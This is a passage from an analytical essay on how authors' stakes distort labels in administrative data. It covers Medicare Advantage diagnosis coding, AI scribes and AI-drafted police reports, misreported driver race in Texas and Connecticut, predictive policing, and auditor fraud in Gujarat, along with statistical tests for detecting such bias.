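The published dollar figures also conflict. MedPAC attributes $22 billion of extra payments in 2026 to coding intensity, while KFF, citing MedPAC, gives $28 billion, which is MedPAC's figure for 2025. Only the $22 billion figure fits MedPAC's total for 2026. MedPAC estimates that the government pays $76 billion more for private-plan members than traditional Medicare would have spent on them. That total is $57 billion from plans attracting people who cost less than their scores predict, plus $22 billion from coding, minus the roughly $3 billion by which plans would otherwise have cost less than traditional Medicare.

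CMS and MedPAC share a method, so their agreement can't confirm its assumption that people of the same age, sex, Medicaid status (Medicaid is the public insurance for people on low incomes) and residence in an institution are equally ill in both programmes. The method treats any remaining difference in illness as coding, as a poster by MedPAC (2026) acknowledges. The estimates are therefore too high if private plans' members are sicker than the people they are compared with, and too low if they are healthier. MedPAC found that adding other characteristics made little difference. Studies that handle the problem in other ways have also found large gaps. *Coding intensity variation in Medicare Advantage* (2025), by Curto and colleagues, accounted for differences in mortality and estimated a gap of 8.4% for 2014. Another study that MedPAC cites followed people who switched from traditional Medicare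 to private plans and estimated 18.6% for 2021.

It seems safe to conclude that payment has a substantial effect on recorded diagnoses. The 4% for 2026 is much less certain, because it is projected from a single year of V28 data. It may also not last. After the 5.9% cut took full effect in 2018, the remainder grew from 3% to 10% in four years. Correa and Patil's *The Game(ing) isn't Over* reports that companies are already selling training and AI tools to maximize payment under V28.

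### What the payment figures mean for labels

Coding intensity can fall without the diagnoses becoming more accurate. MedPAC calculated that coding intensity in 2024 was 8.8 points lower under V28 than under the old formula, but it was scoring the same year's diagnoses in two ways, so a model trained on the 2024 records would get the same labels under either formula. The 5.9% cut doesn't change the labels either. Geruso and Layton point out that it doesn't weaken the incentive, because an insurer that can get $1.50 of extra revenue from a $1.00 chart review will keep buying chart reviews.

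A developer also cannot correct the labels by adjusting for the average inflation. Curto and colleagues found inflation ranging from 1.1% to 22.2% across the 20 largest contracts. In MedPAC's 2024 figures, the ten largest insurers range from about 8% below traditional Medicare to about 20% above it. A uniform 10% correction would make some insurers' records less accurate. The correction would also have to be applied to particular diagnoses, because payment depends on which diagnoses are recorded.

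Traditional Medicare is an imperfect baseline. Its doctors have little reason to record a condition that isn't the purpose of the visit, so some of the gap is illness they didn't record. Traditional Medicare also pays hospitals by diagnosis for inpatient stays, and Geruso and Layton cite work showing that hospital coding responds when the price of a code changes. Even where no payment depends on the diagnosis, doctors in different places record diagnoses differently.

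Finding out which side is closer to the truth requires a measure of patients' health that the payment doesn't affect. MedPAC describes a study by Oseran and colleagues, who used laboratory results and medical records and adjusted for age and sex. They found that diabetes was more common in private plans than in traditional Medicare, but obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and chronic kidney disease were not. In the diagnoses that insurers submit for payment, however, obesity appears 96% more often than in traditional Medicare and moderate kidney disease 56% more often. Those percentages come from a different study and the populations don't match exactly, but differences that large are hard to attribute to sampling.

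The study rules out the explanation that the insurers' members are sicker in these respects, but the extra diagnoses could still be correct. If obesity is equally common in both groups, traditional Medicare's doctors may be failing to record it, which is quite plausible. To estimate the rate of false positives, a developer needs to check individual patients.

A yes-or-no label for diabetes would hide a distortion in how severity is recorded. MedPAC had earlier found that private plans reported diabetes without complications less often than traditional Medicare did, and diabetes with complications far more often. A model trained on such records might predict fairly well whether someone has diabetes, but a model that predicts severity would learn the insurers' tendency to report complications.

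V28 gives every level of diabetes the same weight, so since the phase-in began there has been less and less to gain from recording the graver kind. That allows a second form of the test, in which the rule changes and the authors stay the same. Suppose that insurers recorded some condition in 30% of members before a change that ended the extra payment, and in 25% afterwards, while the rate in traditional Medicare went from 22% to 23%. The estimated effect of payment is

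(30 − 22) − (25 − 23) = 6 points

Subtracting the change in traditional Medicare removes the effect of anything that affected everybody, such as a new screening guideline. The result is wrong if something else changed for only one group in the same years, and a three-year phase-in makes that harder to rule out. Repeating the calculation for a condition that never affected payment provides a further check. If it also shows a 6-point change, payment is probably not the reason.

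*Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* describes CMS's own audit, which checks a small sample of members in each contract for diagnoses that the medical record does not support. The audit catches codes with no basis in the notes, but it does not test whether the notes are accurate, and the person who wrote them may also have had a stake.

### Comparing notes with what happened in the room

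When all the notes were written under one payment rule, researchers can instead compare what doctors wrote with what they did. For *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl et al., 2019), observers followed nine trainee emergency doctors through 180 patient visits while an audio recorder ran. In their notes, the doctors listed the body systems, such as heart, lungs and digestion, that they said they had asked about and those they said they had examined. The recordings confirmed 38.5% of the systems the doctors claimed to have asked about, and the observers confirmed 53.2% of the claimed examinations they were able to check.

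American billing rules at the time counted these systems towards a higher-paying visit. Trainees are salaried, though, so the money went to the hospital, and the study can't separate the influence of payment from that of habit or of templates that fill in a full set of normal findings at one click. Nine doctors are also too few to estimate a rate for the profession. The study does show that "lungs clear" in a note may not mean that anyone listened to the lungs. This is a serious problem for a model that learns from notes, because a finding that nobody looked for enters the data as a negative.

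*How accurate is the medical record?* (Weiner and colleagues, 2020) gives more evidence of whether errors favor higher payment. Actors posing as patients carried hidden recorders on 105 visits to 36 doctors. The notes contained 181 findings that had not occurred and left out 455 that had. Although omissions were more common, the note supported a higher charge than the recording in 21 cases and a lower one in 4. Errors unrelated to payment would have raised and lowered the charge about equally often. Counting how many errors raise the payment and how many lower it can therefore serve as a test where there is no second payment rule to compare with.

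Fear of blame could also produce this pattern. The Dutch physicians recognised that a note listing a thorough examination helps a doctor who faces a complaint. Both motives favour answering "yes" to "did the doctor examine this?", and neither study can be used to separate their effects. One could try to separate them by studying doctors who can be sued but whose billing doesn't depend on the length of the note.

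Doctors' motives can conflict when they record whether a patient has a disease. A firm diagnosis may bring in more money, but writing "possible" is safer for the doctor if the diagnosis turns out to be wrong. Under American coding rules, a coder may not record an outpatient diagnosis that the doctor calls "probable" or "suspected", so one cautious word can turn a positive label into a missing one.

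### AI scribes

An AI scribe is a program that drafts the medical note from the conversation between doctor and patient. Doctors adopted these tools to spend fewer evenings typing, and independent evaluations find less burnout. In *Policy brief*, Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) describe how vendors have since shifted their sales pitch towards revenue. One vendor, Ambience Healthcare, announced in July 2025 that its platform "drives revenue-cycle performance". A scribe's vendor can therefore also have a stake in the label.

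The early figures, which Dai and colleagues collected, all show increases:

- Riverside Health, in Virginia, saw a 14% rise in payment-relevant diagnoses per visit and an 11% rise in the units that measure doctors' billable work. The vendor, Abridge, published these numbers.
- Clinicians at Northwestern Medicine who used Nuance's scribe billed more high-level visits on average. This comes from a report by the health system and Microsoft, which owns Nuance.
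- A 2024 study at Texas Oncology found that documented diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit.

Sellers and satisfied customers have reason to publicise good results, and a rise over time can have other causes, such as a coding campaign in the same months. The doctors who try an AI scribe first may also be the ones most interested in billing. Still, one would expect a rise, because a doctor who is tired at the end of a clinic may leave out a patient's old kidney problem, and fatigue doesn't affect a program.

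Dai and colleagues lean towards the view that the increase often reflects details that busy clinicians used to omit. That fits with Weiner and colleagues, who found many more omissions than inventions. If this view is right, scribes raise sensitivity, and labels written after scribes were introduced are better to train on. But scribes may instead raise the false positive rate, by turning passing mentions into diagnoses or by prompting for conditions that increase the payment. Health insurers are acting as if they believe at least some of this. In October 2025, Cigna began automatically lowering many claims for complex visits by one level unless the documentation clearly supported them.

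A count of diagnoses can't settle the matter, for the same reason that an 8-point gap couldn't. But scribes record audio of the visit, which earlier studies needed hidden recorders to get. Dai and colleagues suggest random audits that compare the audio with the signed note. At Texas Oncology, such an audit would measure what share of the additional 1.1 diagnoses per visit the recordings support. Audio is a limited standard because it shows only what people said, which may not be true. If a doctor remarks that someone's kidneys are "a bit slow" and the draft reads "chronic kidney disease, stage 3", a reviewer with only the recording would have to guess whether the diagnosis is right, and a blood test would be better evidence.

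The payment comparison can help here too, because many doctors use the same scribe software for private-plan and traditional Medicare patients. If the scribe is only recovering omitted facts, diagnoses should rise by similar amounts in both groups, or perhaps by more in traditional Medicare, where doctors had omitted more. A larger rise among private-plan patients would suggest that payment is influencing the notes. Similar rises would be harder to interpret, because a scribe that prompts for well-paid conditions may do so for every patient, whoever is paying, and inflate diagnoses equally in both groups.

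Clinicians' edits to the draft also matter. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) describes a study that pairs AI drafts with the final notes to see how clinicians change expressions of uncertainty. One reason to expect changes is that patients and doctors talk in everyday language, so the conversation the program works from may lack the usual clinical qualifiers. Clinicians in earlier interviews also said they "tend to hedge more in medicine" and wanted drafts to be cautious by default.

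The direction of these edits helps a developer judge the labels. Adding "possible" to a draft diagnosis of "pneumonia" removes an outpatient diagnosis from the billing record, and deleting the word adds one. A developer who has both versions can count the edits in each direction and check whether the balance differs for conditions that affect payment. An unusually high share of deletions for well-paid conditions would be a warning sign, although clinicians also delete a qualifier when the test result comes back. Unedited sentences are harder to use. Dai and colleagues want health systems to switch off automatic acceptance of drafts and require clinicians to review each diagnosis. Without that review, an unchanged diagnosis may mean that the clinician agreed with it or never read it.

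## Testing police records written by the officers involved

Police pay seldom depends on a single entry in a report, so there are rarely two payment rules to compare. But an officer's stake in an entry often depends on how the encounter turned out. An officer who searched a car and found drugs has little to explain, while one who searched and found nothing may have to justify the search. A developer can therefore compare error rates by outcome:

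gap = error rate when the outcome is awkward for the author − error rate when it isn't

An officer who misjudges drivers' race in bad light should do so about as often when a search finds something as when it finds nothing. Such honest mistakes leave the gap between the two error rates near zero, however common they are. The test needs an estimate of the driver's actual race, but a rough one is enough if its errors don't vary with the outcome of the search.

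### Failed searches in Texas

Luh (2022), in *Not so black and white*, applied this test to searches by Texas highway troopers from 2010 to 2015. Texas publishes yearly figures on stops and searches by race, and a common way to check such figures for discrimination is to compare hit rates, the share of searches that find contraband. If troopers search Hispanic drivers on weaker suspicion than White drivers, the Hispanic hit rate will be lower. A trooper can hide this by recording some failed searches of Hispanic drivers as searches of White drivers.

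Suppose a trooper searches 100 Hispanic drivers and finds contraband on 25, and searches 100 White drivers and finds it on 40. The hit rates are 25% and 40%. If the trooper records 20 of the failed Hispanic searches as White, they become

Hispanic: 25 / 80 = 31%

White: 40 / 120 = 33%

and most of the difference disappears. Recording *successful* Hispanic searches as White would lower the Hispanic hit rate and make the trooper look worse. It would also be riskier, since a driver caught with contraband may end up before a judge, who can see both the driver and the form.

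Luh's model makes the argument precise. A trooper searches when the probability of finding contraband is at least c, the trooper's cost of searching. A trooper is biased against Hispanic drivers if c is lower for them than for White drivers. Misreporting carries an extra cost μ, for the risk of getting caught, and a trooper does it only if

c(Hispanic) + μ ≤ c(White)

Since μ is above zero, a trooper with equal search costs never misreports, so Luh infers racial bias from misreporting. This inference is questionable because the model makes the risk of punishment depend on how biased troopers are, not on how biased they look. An unbiased trooper with a low Hispanic hit rate, perhaps through bad luck, would have much the same reason to misreport.

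Before November 2015, troopers recorded race by their own "best judgement". The Austin television station KXAN then reported that they had listed large numbers of minority drivers as White. According to IRE, the association of investigative reporters, KXAN's reporters tracked down drivers and asked their race. One man from Taiwan was baffled to learn that he had been recorded as White. The reporters also obtained dashcam video. Poynter (2016) describes a stop in which the driver told a Spanish-speaking trooper, in Spanish, that he was from Mexico. The trooper wrote "White", despite having more than the driver's appearance to go on. Journalists chose which videos to request and show, so these examples can't give an error rate. They also don't show why the trooper wrote "White".

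Luh had the drivers' names and home addresses, and kept the trooper's entry unless other evidence strongly contradicted it. Luh reclassified a driver as Hispanic if census data showed at least a 90% chance that a person with that surname was Hispanic and more than 75% of people in the driver's ZIP code area were Hispanic, or if the driver lived in a Spanish-speaking country. A person named "Mendez", for example, has a 92% chance of being Hispanic.

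This gave 48,780 searches of drivers whom Luh classed as Hispanic. The race the trooper recorded differed from the inferred race in about 26% of them. After adjustment for county, time and vehicle type, mismatches were 2.3 percentage points more common when the search had failed. The standard error implies a range of roughly 0.6 to 4.0 points. About three-quarters of the searches failed, so this difference amounts to some 830 extra mismatches over six years.

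The Department of Public Safety blamed a computer glitch. A glitch unrelated to the result of the search should have left no gap, so the gap is evidence against a glitch being the whole explanation. Most of the disagreement, however, has nothing to do with the outcome. Hispanic is officially an ethnicity, and a Hispanic driver can also be White, so some entries weren't strictly wrong. Some agencies hardly use the category at all. ProPublica found that deputies in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, identified six people as Hispanic in more than 73,000 traffic tickets, though Hispanic people made up 18% of the parish's population. If deputies list nearly every Hispanic driver as White, the error rate is enormous but the gap is zero. The test therefore misses errors that don't depend on the outcome, even deliberate ones.

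### How the gap could arise without concealment

The name method is the most obvious weak point. A person may have a Hispanic surname by marriage, or live in a mostly Hispanic area and identify as White. If a trooper correctly records such a driver as White, the analysis counts a disagreement. These mistakes are harmless only if they are equally common in failed and successful searches. Luh acknowledges this, and repeated the trooper-level analysis with cutoffs between 75% and 90% to check that the results didn't depend on the threshold. That check doesn't test whether the method's mistakes vary with the outcome of the search.

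A small variation would be enough. Let a be the share of drivers in the group who really are Hispanic, and m the share of those whom troopers list as White. If troopers list everyone else in the group as White, the disagreement rate is

(1 − a) + a × m

Suppose troopers record 7% of Hispanic drivers incorrectly, whatever the search finds. If a is 80% among successful searches, the disagreement rate is 20% + 5.6% = 25.6%. If a is 77.5% among failed searches, the rate is 22.5% + 5.4% = 27.9%. A 2.5-point difference in the accuracy of the name method would therefore reproduce Luh's result without any misreporting that depends on the search's outcome.

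There is some reason to expect the difference to go the other way. Searches of White drivers found contraband more often than searches of Hispanic drivers did, so White drivers whom the method misclassifies should be overrepresented among successful searches. That would hide misreporting rather than create a false appearance of it. But the misclassified drivers mostly live in heavily Hispanic areas and may not resemble other White drivers.

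The effort troopers put into their records is a more awkward problem, because it affects the label itself. Finding contraband often leads to an arrest, a longer conversation and more paperwork, so the trooper has more chances to notice a wrong entry and knows that other people will read it. After a failed search, the driver leaves and nobody looks at the form again. Honest but hasty troopers could therefore make more mistakes when recording failed searches.

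A developer could test for haste by running the same comparison on entries that nobody has reason to distort, such as the age or make of the car. If those are also less accurate after failed searches, haste is at least part of the explanation. The developer could also look for errors in the opposite direction, since a hasty trooper should sometimes list a White driver as Hispanic, while a trooper protecting a hit rate has no reason to do so after a failed search. Luh did run the comparison for other groups of drivers. Luh found no evidence of a gap for Black drivers, but the name method detected disagreement in only 0.2% of those searches, which left few cases to compare. The gap for Asian drivers was 1.6 points, but the sample of 1,454 searches was too small to distinguish it from zero.

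### Can the test identify individual troopers?

Luh also estimated a gap for each trooper. The average gap was 4.2 points, but the average standard error was about 50 points. There were only around 35 relevant searches per trooper, and for most troopers fewer than ten of those will have succeeded.

The usual remedy for such noise is shrinkage, which moves each estimate towards the average, further if it is less precise:

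adjusted gap = B × (trooper's gap) + (1 − B) × (average gap)

B = (true variance between troopers) / (true variance + squared standard error)

If troopers' true gaps have a standard deviation of 10 points, and one trooper has a measured gap of 50 points with a standard error of 50, then B = 100 / (100 + 2,500), or about 4%. With an average gap of 4 points, the adjusted estimate is about 6 points, so nearly all of the measured gap was noise. In Luh's data, shrinkage cut the standard deviation of the estimates from 27.6 points to 5.8.

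In the quarter of troopers with the lowest estimates, the average gap was −28.5 points, meaning that they listed Hispanic drivers as White more often after *successful* searches. The top quarter averaged +36.3. Protecting a hit rate can't explain the negative gaps, and their size suggests how much of the positive gaps could be chance. An earlier draft, *Not So Black and White* (Luh, 2020), put the share of troopers who misreported at over 30%. A developer shouldn't rely on such a figure, let alone use it to discipline anyone.

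The finding that misreporting raised the Hispanic hit rate by 17% applies only to the quarter of troopers with the largest gaps, not to the whole state. Their recorded Hispanic hit rate was about 6 points higher than the comparison with other troopers would predict, against an average of 34%. Across all troopers, the Hispanic hit rate was 27.7% using the recorded race and 24.7% using the inferred race, while the White rate was 38.1% and 40.2%. An analyst using the official entries would therefore still have found a difference between the two groups, but of 10.4 points instead of 15.5.

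The 17% is partly a result of how the troopers were sorted. Troopers are in the top quarter because their disagreements were concentrated in failed searches, and removing failed searches from the Hispanic count raises the Hispanic hit rate whether the disagreements came from concealment or chance.

By 23 November 2015, about two weeks after KXAN's report, the department required troopers to ask drivers their race. The recorded search rate for Hispanic drivers, which had been lower than the rate for White drivers for years, then rose above it. In the top quarter of troopers, the recorded Hispanic hit rate fell by about 10 points relative to the comparison group. When Luh instead used inferred race for the earlier years, the fall was 3.5 points and could have been chance. This fits troopers changing how they filled in the form more than whom they searched. It also fits regression to the mean,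 since troopers selected for an extreme result in one period will usually be less extreme in the next.

The evidence from pay is even weaker. By 2019, monthly salaries had grown by $89 less for troopers in the top quarter than for the comparison group, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after shrinkage. Salaries had also grown by $102 less in the bottom quarter, whose errors had made troopers look *more* biased. The rule change is much better evidence about the labels than about troopers' careers. For a developer, entries from before and after November 2015 are different labels, even though the column has the same name.

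### Connecticut's tickets without a court record

Connecticut law requires police officers to report the race of drivers they stop, and the courts keep their own record of every ticket. In 2018, police leaders found that four state troopers had invented hundreds of tickets to look more productive. After journalists revealed this in 2022, analysts at the University of Connecticut compared more than 800,000 infraction records from 2014 to 2021 with the court system's data.

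The June 2023 audit found that at least 25,966 records in the racial profiling data, about 3%, had no match in the court data, according to Insurance Journal's *Audit Finds Connecticut State Police Falsified Traffic Stop Data*. With looser criteria, the number could be as high as 58,553. The unmatched records were more likely to list the driver as White. Tickets in the court data but missing from the racial profiling data more often involved Black or Hispanic drivers, CT Mirror reported. Both errors overstated the share of stopped drivers who were White.

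The audit called the unmatched records "falsified", though its analysts said they hadn't tried to determine whether anyone had falsified them on purpose. The word was an unfortunate choice because most readers probably took it to mean that the troopers had lied, when the analysts had established only that the records didn't match.

A team led by Deirdre Daly, a former federal prosecutor appointed by the governor, used interviews and internal emails to investigate whether officers had acted intentionally. In February 2024 it concluded that 74 of the 81 serving officers the audit had flagged probably had not. The team blamed carelessness, poor training, dispatchers' errors and faulty equipment. Some officers, for example, had entered racial data for a traffic stop after writing a parking ticket. The team found no evidence that anyone had meant to skew the racial data, but thought that seven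 officers might have falsified records, one of them by entering verbal warnings as tickets to raise his numbers.

The evidence was thinner for retired officers, who didn't have to cooperate. According to CT Examiner's *Report Largely Clears State Police of Falsifying Traffic Stop Data* (2024), the team judged that 32 of the 49 were unlikely to have knowingly falsified records and could reach no finding on 14. Ken Barone, who co-wrote the audit, replied that the 20 or 25 officers with the most serious discrepancies had all retired. The investigation also relied on the state police's own attempt to match the records, and it didn't examine whether officers had deliberately left stops out.

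State prosecutors brought no charges (Insurance Journal, *No State Charges for Connecticut Troopers Cited in False Ticket Data Probe*, 2024), and the US Justice Department closed its investigation without charges (Connecticut Public, *Feds close investigation into CT state police ticketing scandal*, 2024). The seven internal cases were still awaiting a final decision at that point, in August 2024. The governor called the outcome a vindication. Investigators didn't find a conspiracy to deceive the racial profiling board, but closing a criminal case doesn't make the entries correct. Barone noted that Daly's team had confirmed significant inaccuracies.

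The errors could lean towards White drivers even if nobody wanted them to. A trooper who invents a stop to meet a target still has to enter a race, and may put the most common one. Or, if many of the unmatched tickets were really warnings, and White drivers got more warnings, the extra records would disproportionately list White drivers. In either case, a stake in the number of tickets would distort the race column as a side effect. Neither explanation has been established, but both are reasons to look for distortion in fields that the author had no particular wish to change.

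Connecticut has a large racial skew with little evidence of a racial motive. Texas has a small gap in the direction a racial motive would predict, but there has been no public inquiry into what individual troopers intended. Neither pattern shows why someone wrote a particular entry, but a developer can decide not to trust the race column without knowing the reason.

The cause of the errors matters for what to do next. If old equipment caused most of them, records should improve once patrol cars have proper terminals, and the number of discrepancies in Connecticut did fall over the period. If pressure for productivity caused them, better terminals would let troopers enter false tickets faster. One could check whether unmatched tickets bunch shortly before performance reviews, or among troopers who were applying for better assignments, since equipment failures shouldn't follow the timing of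 reviews or applications.

### Stops that never enter the record

The Texas test covers only searches that troopers recorded. A trooper who finds nothing could also leave the search off the form, which would raise the hit rate without producing a wrong race entry. The court data revealed some missing tickets in Connecticut, but no second record exists for people whom the police watched and decided not to stop.

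*Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) showed that if officers discriminate when deciding whom to investigate, the groups in their records are no longer comparable. Estimates of discrimination after the stop are then biased too, even in a study that covers only the people police stopped.

In an invented example, police stop 100 White drivers, all on serious grounds, and use force on 20. They stop 100 Black drivers on equally serious grounds and use force on 24. They stop another 100 Black drivers for trivial reasons that they would not have stopped a White driver for, and use force on 4.

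| | White drivers | Black drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Stops on serious grounds | 100 | 100 |
| Force in those stops | 20 (20%) | 24 (24%) |
| Stops on trivial grounds | 0 | 100 |
| Force in those stops | – | 4 (4%) |
| Force in all recorded stops | 20% | 14% |

Here the police use more force against Black drivers than White drivers in equally serious situations, and also stop Black drivers more readily. Yet the records show force in 14% of stops of Black drivers and 20% of stops of White drivers. Even if every entry is accurate, a model trained on these records would predict a lower risk of force for Black drivers.

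An analyst could compare the serious stops separately if officers recorded their reasons honestly and in enough detail. But the officer who made a trivial stop also writes the reason for it, and has an interest in making it sound serious.

Correcting for the missing cases requires information from outside the file. Knox and colleagues took ρ, a measure of the severity of racial bias in the decision to stop someone, from a separate analysis. They then calculated limits on how much discrimination in the use of force was consistent with it. Their article gave ρ as 0.32 for comparisons involving Black civilians and 0.35 for those involving Hispanic civilians. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo later revisited these values in *Corrigendum*. A separate *Erratum* corrects the sentence in which the article described one revised estimate as eleven times larger than an earlier one. Readers should check the corrected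 versions before quoting the size of the effect, though the argument about selection doesn't depend on these numbers.

### Predictive policing and the old files

Predictive policing systems use past police data to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved in it. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) examined whether police departments had built such systems on records from periods when they were breaking the law. The study covered 13 US jurisdictions that had developed or used predictive tools while under investigation or court-supervised reform for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. In nine of them, data from the unlawful period was available to the predictive system.

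In Chicago, the suspect records went directly into the city's system. In New Orleans, Richardson and colleagues found an extremely high risk that such records had been or could be used in the same way. In Maricopa County, Arizona, they documented the misconduct but couldn't find out enough about the software to assess the risk. Showing that a system had access to the records doesn't prove that its forecasts were wrong. The researchers didn't retrain any system without the records to see what changed, and the secrecy of vendors and police departments would have made that very hard.

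In their account of New York, the same police department had incentives both to undercount crime and to overcount it. More than 100 retired senior officers said in a survey that pressure to show falling crime had led some supervisors and precinct commanders to manipulate the figures. Some commanders went to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing complaints. At the same time, officers with quotas for arrests and summonses falsified records or planted drugs on innocent people. Serious crimes were therefore likely to have too few positive labels and minor offences too many, and averaging the errors across the two categories would hide both problems.

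A forecast can also affect its own future training data. Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a year, but police record 60 in one and 40 in the other because they have patrolled the first more. If the software divides patrols in proportion to recorded crime, and officers record offences in proportion to patrols, next year's figures will again be 60 and 40. The forecast will look accurate every year, although both districts have the same number of offences. If the software instead sends most patrols to whichever district has more recorded crime, the difference will grow.

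Some vendors leave out arrests and stops, where officers have the most discretion. Richardson and colleagues point out that calls for service can also contain false accusations, and that vendors reveal less about how they handle those. They also note that court-ordered reform typically changes officers' future conduct but leaves old records unchanged. A developer should treat the dates of an investigation or settlement like the dates of a payment rule, and compare models trained on records from before and after. Models that predict whether a search will find contraband have the further problem that nobody knows what unsearched cars contained, which affects the choice of outcome.

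### Reports drafted from body-camera audio

Some police reports can be checked against video, much as doctors' notes were checked against hidden recordings. KXAN did this for the race column with dashcam examples. Estimating how often written reports are wrong would require choosing stops at random and coding the footage without seeing the report. But a camera on an officer's chest may miss what the officer's hands are doing, and the officer decides when to switch it on, so the gaps in the footage may depend on the outcome.

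Software now drafts the report from the same recordings. Axon, which makes body cameras and Tasers, launched Draft One in 2024. The program transcribes the camera's audio, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative with blanks for the officer to fill in. The officer then edits and signs it.

Axon promotes its report-writing software mainly as a way to save time. In a randomised trial with the police in Manchester, New Hampshire, Ian Adams and colleagues found that the software did not make officers any faster at writing reports (*No Man's Hand*, 2024). Accuracy is harder to judge. Axon has published a blinded comparison in which reviewers rated drafts for qualities such as completeness and neutrality, but a report can read as complete and neutral and still be false. Some mistakes are easy to catch and don't benefit the officer. During a police trial of report-writing software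 in Heber City, Utah, one draft described an officer turning into a frog, because a Disney film was playing in the background. The errors that matter for training are plausible ones that favour the officer who signs the report.

Audio constrains the officer in one respect. If a driver says "I don't consent to a search", the sentence should be in the transcript, and an officer who wants it out of the report has to delete it. An officer writing the report from scratch could leave it out.

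But audio can't establish many of the details an officer has a stake in, such as whether a man reached for his waistband, whether he pulled his arm away, or why the officer found him suspicious. The officer adds these from memory after reading the draft, knowing how the encounter ended. They may look better supported than they are because the text around them came from a recording.

An officer can also influence the draft by what they say during the incident. If an officer shouts "Stop resisting" at someone who is lying still, the words go into the transcript, and a language model may reasonably infer that the person resisted. The officer's stake then affects the report before anyone starts writing it. Only the video might reveal this, because comparing the draft with the final version shows only later changes.

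Draft One may weaken the officer's stake in the report or hide it, depending largely on whether the department keeps the software's draft. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported that Draft One did not save its original drafts, so nobody could later tell which sentences came from the program and which from the officer. An officer challenged in court over a false statement could blame the software. A developer who trained on the signed reports could not separate the officer's writing from the software's.

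State laws differ on whether police departments must keep the AI draft of a report. Utah's 2025 law requires a report written with generative AI to include a disclosure, and its author to certify that they checked it for accuracy, but it doesn't require the department to keep the draft. California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure and a signed verification by the officer. It also requires departments to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the official report, along with a record of who used the software and which footage it drew on. For someone judging the labels, the duty to keep the draft is much more useful than the disclosure, because the draft makes it possible to see what the officer changed.

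With both versions, a developer can apply the outcome-dependent test to the edits. Where an officer added that somebody resisted, a person who knows nothing else about the case can check the addition against the video. If the footage contradicted, say, 4% of these additions when nobody complained about the arrest and 12% when the officer knew of a complaint before signing, the gap would be evidence that the threat of blame affects what officers write. The same doubts would apply as in Texas, since people may complain more often about arrests that were confusing. Additions about things the camera couldn't have captured need a separate count. If they too become more common after a complaint, the video can't show whether they are false, but a developer would have good reason not to treat them as ground truth.

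## Auditors paid by the audited, and independent checks on a sample

Comparing payment rules or outcomes can show that a stake affects the labels, but it leaves doubt about how many labels are wrong. Estimating that number requires someone without the author's stake to measure a random sample of the cases again. This is the strongest test, since it doesn't need a second payment rule or the assumption that two groups of authors saw similar cases. It is also the most expensive, because someone has to go and inspect each sampled case.

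### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report the results to the state regulator. Auditors who filed false reports risked losing their certification. But according to Duflo and three co-authors, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

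Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator from 2009. It covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. A control group of 240 plants kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
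- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the re-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

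Towards the end, the colleges also made surprise re-checks at control plants. They found 55.7% of readings within the legal limit, while the plants' own auditors had reported about 84.5%. The finding that 29% of control audits falsely reported compliance comes from this 29-point gap. If a violation is the positive label, 44.3% of cases were truly positive and the auditors labeled only 15.5% positive, so their sensitivity was at most 35%.

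The rate of false compliance reports was 23 points lower among the treated plants, a fall of about 80%. Advance notice of the audits doesn't explain this difference, because plants in both groups knew the date and could have run their filters properly that day, in which case an honest auditor would have recorded low pollution. The new system didn't simply attract better auditors either, since some audit firms worked in both groups and reported more violations under the new rules. The 29% figure is a little less certain, because the researchers didn't choose the control plants for re-checking entirely at random. They favoured plants whose auditors also worked in the treated group.

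About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at treated plants than at control plants. The worst polluters accounted for nearly all of the fall, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed, probably because of how the regulator set penalties. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases just above the limit, but in over 70% of cases at more than ten times the limit. The average fall also partly reflects extreme readings at a few control plants. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

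The researchers warn that they can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every treated plant got all four. Pay for accuracy may have had an effect of its own, since the pollution that auditors reported at treated plants jumped when that pay began, but the researchers did not randomise the timing. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would stay valuable despite the re-checks. If nobody checked, auditors could keep a higher fee for themselves or share it with the plant. A developer who adopts only one of the four changes shouldn't expect an 80% improvement.

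### Clustering just below a limit

The auditors' readings looked suspicious even without the re-checks. The legal limit for suspended particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in a plant's emissions, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At control plants, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, and only 7% were above it. In the re-checks, 19% of readings fell in that range and 59% were above the limit.

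Emissions vary with the fuel, the workload and the state of the equipment, so the number of honestly reported readings should usually change gradually across a limit. A developer can test for a jump by counting readings in narrow bands on either side. Suppose the bands further out suggest about 100 readings just below the limit and 100 just above, but the file has 200 below and 40 above. That is 100 too many below and 60 too few above. If authors had only changed readings from just above the limit to just below it, the excess would equal the shortfall. The other 40 must have come from somewhere else, such as much higher readings or visits where nobody measured anything.

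Clustering has innocent explanations too. Plants may clean their emissions just enough to pass, or the regulator may have set a limit that most plants could narrowly meet. People also round numbers, which produces a bump at the limit if the limit is a round number. In Gujarat the re-checks ruled out the first two explanations, because the true readings didn't cluster. The absence of clustering proves little, since an auditor who knows about the test can invent more varied numbers.

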